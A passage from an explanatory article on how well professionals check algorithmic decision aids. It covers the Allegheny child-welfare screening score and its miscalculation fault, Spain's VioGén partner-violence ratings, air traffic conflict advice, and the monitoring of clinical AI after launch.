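One result suggests that clinicians learned from the tool. In the earlier study, the share of the AI group's visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed at 45% to 50%. The clinicians were making fewer of the mistakes that the tool looks for, or at least writing notes that triggered fewer alerts. This contrasts with the worry about endoscopists losing skill, perhaps because Penda's clinicians had to reach their own decision before seeing the AI's feedback.

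### A faulty score in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has given them a score from 1 to 20. The score draws on demographics, criminal records, public medical records and past reports about the family, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). Call workers also hear the caller's account of what happened to the child, which the score does not include.

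For some reports, the score sets a default. The county's Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the software preselects an investigation for reports it classifies as high-risk. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, it preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do.

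A technical fault temporarily made the software miscalculate some scores, and the call workers did not know. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this unusual chance to study errors that nobody had planted, comparing the scores shown to workers with the correct ones. Call workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, their decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones they saw.

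This is some of the best evidence that experts can catch a system's errors while doing their jobs. The call workers did it without an explanation of the score. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, and neither depended on the faulty calculation. A worker who heard about a serious injury and saw a low score had good reason to doubt it.

The correct score is only an estimate of risk, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker made the right decision about a child. As a group, the call workers overrode wrong scores more often than right ones, but they may still have accepted many wrong scores.

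The protection may also weaken as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) compared hotline workers and found that the less experienced ones made decisions closer to the score. Senior workers, who had made such decisions before the tool existed, were far more likely to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other facts about the case were similar. The difference could come from what they learned without the tool or simply from longer experience. If it comes from working without the tool, new staff will not learn in the same way, and child welfare agencies lose staff quickly.

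Overriding the score also affects fairness. GroupLens reports that the AFST's recommendations were more racially unequal than the workers' decisions. Unnecessary investigations can harm families, and more than half of Black children in the United States go through an investigation, twice the proportion for White children. Workers who override the score can therefore protect families from unnecessary investigations, as well as protect children the tool has missed.

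In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. If workers elsewhere behave similarly, a fault that moves a score from 9 to 11 may change little, while one that moves it from 10 to 20 could lead to an investigation of the family.

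### Police ratings of partner violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, the police fill in a questionnaire in a system called VioGén. The software, in use since 2007, turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. For most of VioGén's history, the levels ran from "not appreciable" to "extreme". VioGén is a scored questionnaire, much simpler than a neural network, so it is opaque to police officers mainly because they don't see how it weighs the answers.

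An officer who thinks the level is too low can raise it. The organisation Eticas, which audited the system from outside in 2022, reported that officers kept the software's rating in about 95% of cases. In 2024, *The New York Times* described a review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at one of the two lowest levels.

Neither figure shows how often the officers were wrong to accept a rating. Most women in the system receive a low rating, so even a good system would give some later victims a low rating. A 95% acceptance rate would be reasonable if the ratings were usually right. To judge the officers' review, someone would have to compare the ratings they changed with the ones they kept, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did with the Allegheny scores.

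The officer is also in a weaker position than the call worker to question the system. She hears the woman's account, but much of it goes into the questionnaire, so when the result comes back she may feel that it already accounts for everything she knows. She would need to notice something the questions leave out, such as how frightened the woman is to go home, and be willing to give it more weight than an official rating.

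Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025 and abolished the "not appreciable" risk level, so every assessed woman is now rated as being at some risk. This removes the most dangerously reassuring rating, but does not by itself make officers more likely to question a low-risk rating.

### Conflict advice in a control room simulator

An air traffic controller has less time than any of these users. When two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, she has to choose a new heading or altitude for one of them while watching the rest of her sector.

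In *Strategic Conformance* (2016), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested how controllers respond to advice on such conflicts. Sixteen controllers first solved conflicts in a simulator. Later, they saw similar-looking traffic with advice that seemed to come from automation but was either their own earlier solution or a colleague's, disguised so that nobody would recognise it. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, though they also rejected some of their own.

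A colleague's solution would have resolved the conflict too, so the controllers were partly judging whether the advice matched their own way of working. A rejection therefore doesn't necessarily show careful checking, since a controller who rejects unfamiliar advice might be protecting the aircraft or might just prefer to turn the other aircraft. An explanation could help if it showed why the unfamiliar solution was better than the controller's own, but the experiment did not compare advice with and without reasons.

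Such a system could learn each controller's style and give advice she would readily accept. But if it copied her habits closely, it would probably repeat her mistakes, and she would lose the benefit of a second opinion.

### Time, independent information and freedom to refuse

These settings differ in ways that help to explain why checking worked in some of them and not in others:

| Setting | Time for the decision | Information apart from the output | Freedom to refuse |
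|---|---|---|---|
| Lung scans | Extra time, which radiologists chose to spend | Many views of the same spot, and older scans | Complete |
| Mammograms | Less than three minutes | Images and medical history | Complete |
| Bone age | Short, among 40 to 50 other diagnoses a day | The same X-ray and a textbook | Complete |
| TREWS | Up to a few hours | The patient | Complete, after a recorded response |
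| Penda | About 11 minutes for a consultation | The patient | Complete, but coaches discouraged it in the first study |
| Allegheny | Enough to look up records | The caller's account and county records | Sometimes needs a supervisor |
| VioGén | A police interview | The woman's account, much of it already in the questionnaire | Officers can raise the rating |
| Air traffic control | Often a few minutes or less | The radar display | Complete in the simulator |

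Freedom to reject an AI system's output is necessary but does little on its own. The breast radiologists could reject any output and rejected nearly all of it. The Allegheny workers sometimes needed permission to override a score, but they still overrode wrong ones. They had information from outside the system that could contradict it. The lung radiologists had something similar, a scan they could view in many ways.

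Penda's clinicians had ample independent information because the patient was in front of them, yet the panel still disagreed with most of their responses to red alerts. Their situation differs because the alert criticized a decision they had just made, often while the patient was waiting to leave. Accepting it could mean asking more questions, ordering a test or explaining a change of plan. Independent information helps people reject bad advice, but they also need the time and will to act on good advice.

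Extra time does not guarantee a better check either. The bone age radiologists went back to the X-ray when the tool's estimate differed from theirs, but they had nothing new to look at. Lebovitz and colleagues found that all three tools took up more of radiologists' time, even on simple cases. The tools produced a result for every patient, whereas a radiologist consults a colleague only when she is unsure. A hospital that buys such a tool to save time and gives its radiologists more patients may leave them without the time that the lung radiologists spent checking results.

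### Who keeps watch after the launch

Override rates are easy to misread, so an organisation also has to find out which overrides were right. Few seem to do so. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use. In response, the review proposes a six-point checklist for governing a system from design to maintenance.

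Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That goes further than the finding he cites. Twelve studies are a small sample of the systems in use, and a hospital may monitor a system without describing this in a research paper. Clinicians may also report problems informally, but such reports are unlikely to reveal a gradual decline in a system's performance, since each clinician sees only their own patients.

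Hospitals have limited guidance on how to monitor their AI systems better. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for tracking a system's performance and describes the evidence on them as sparse and varied.

Penda's managers, for example, could see what the clinician had written, what colour the model returned and what the final record contained, for more than 8,000 model calls a day. This let them discover in the first month that clinicians were acknowledging red alerts without correcting the problem. A hospital that recorded only whether clinicians had acknowledged each alert would have missed this.
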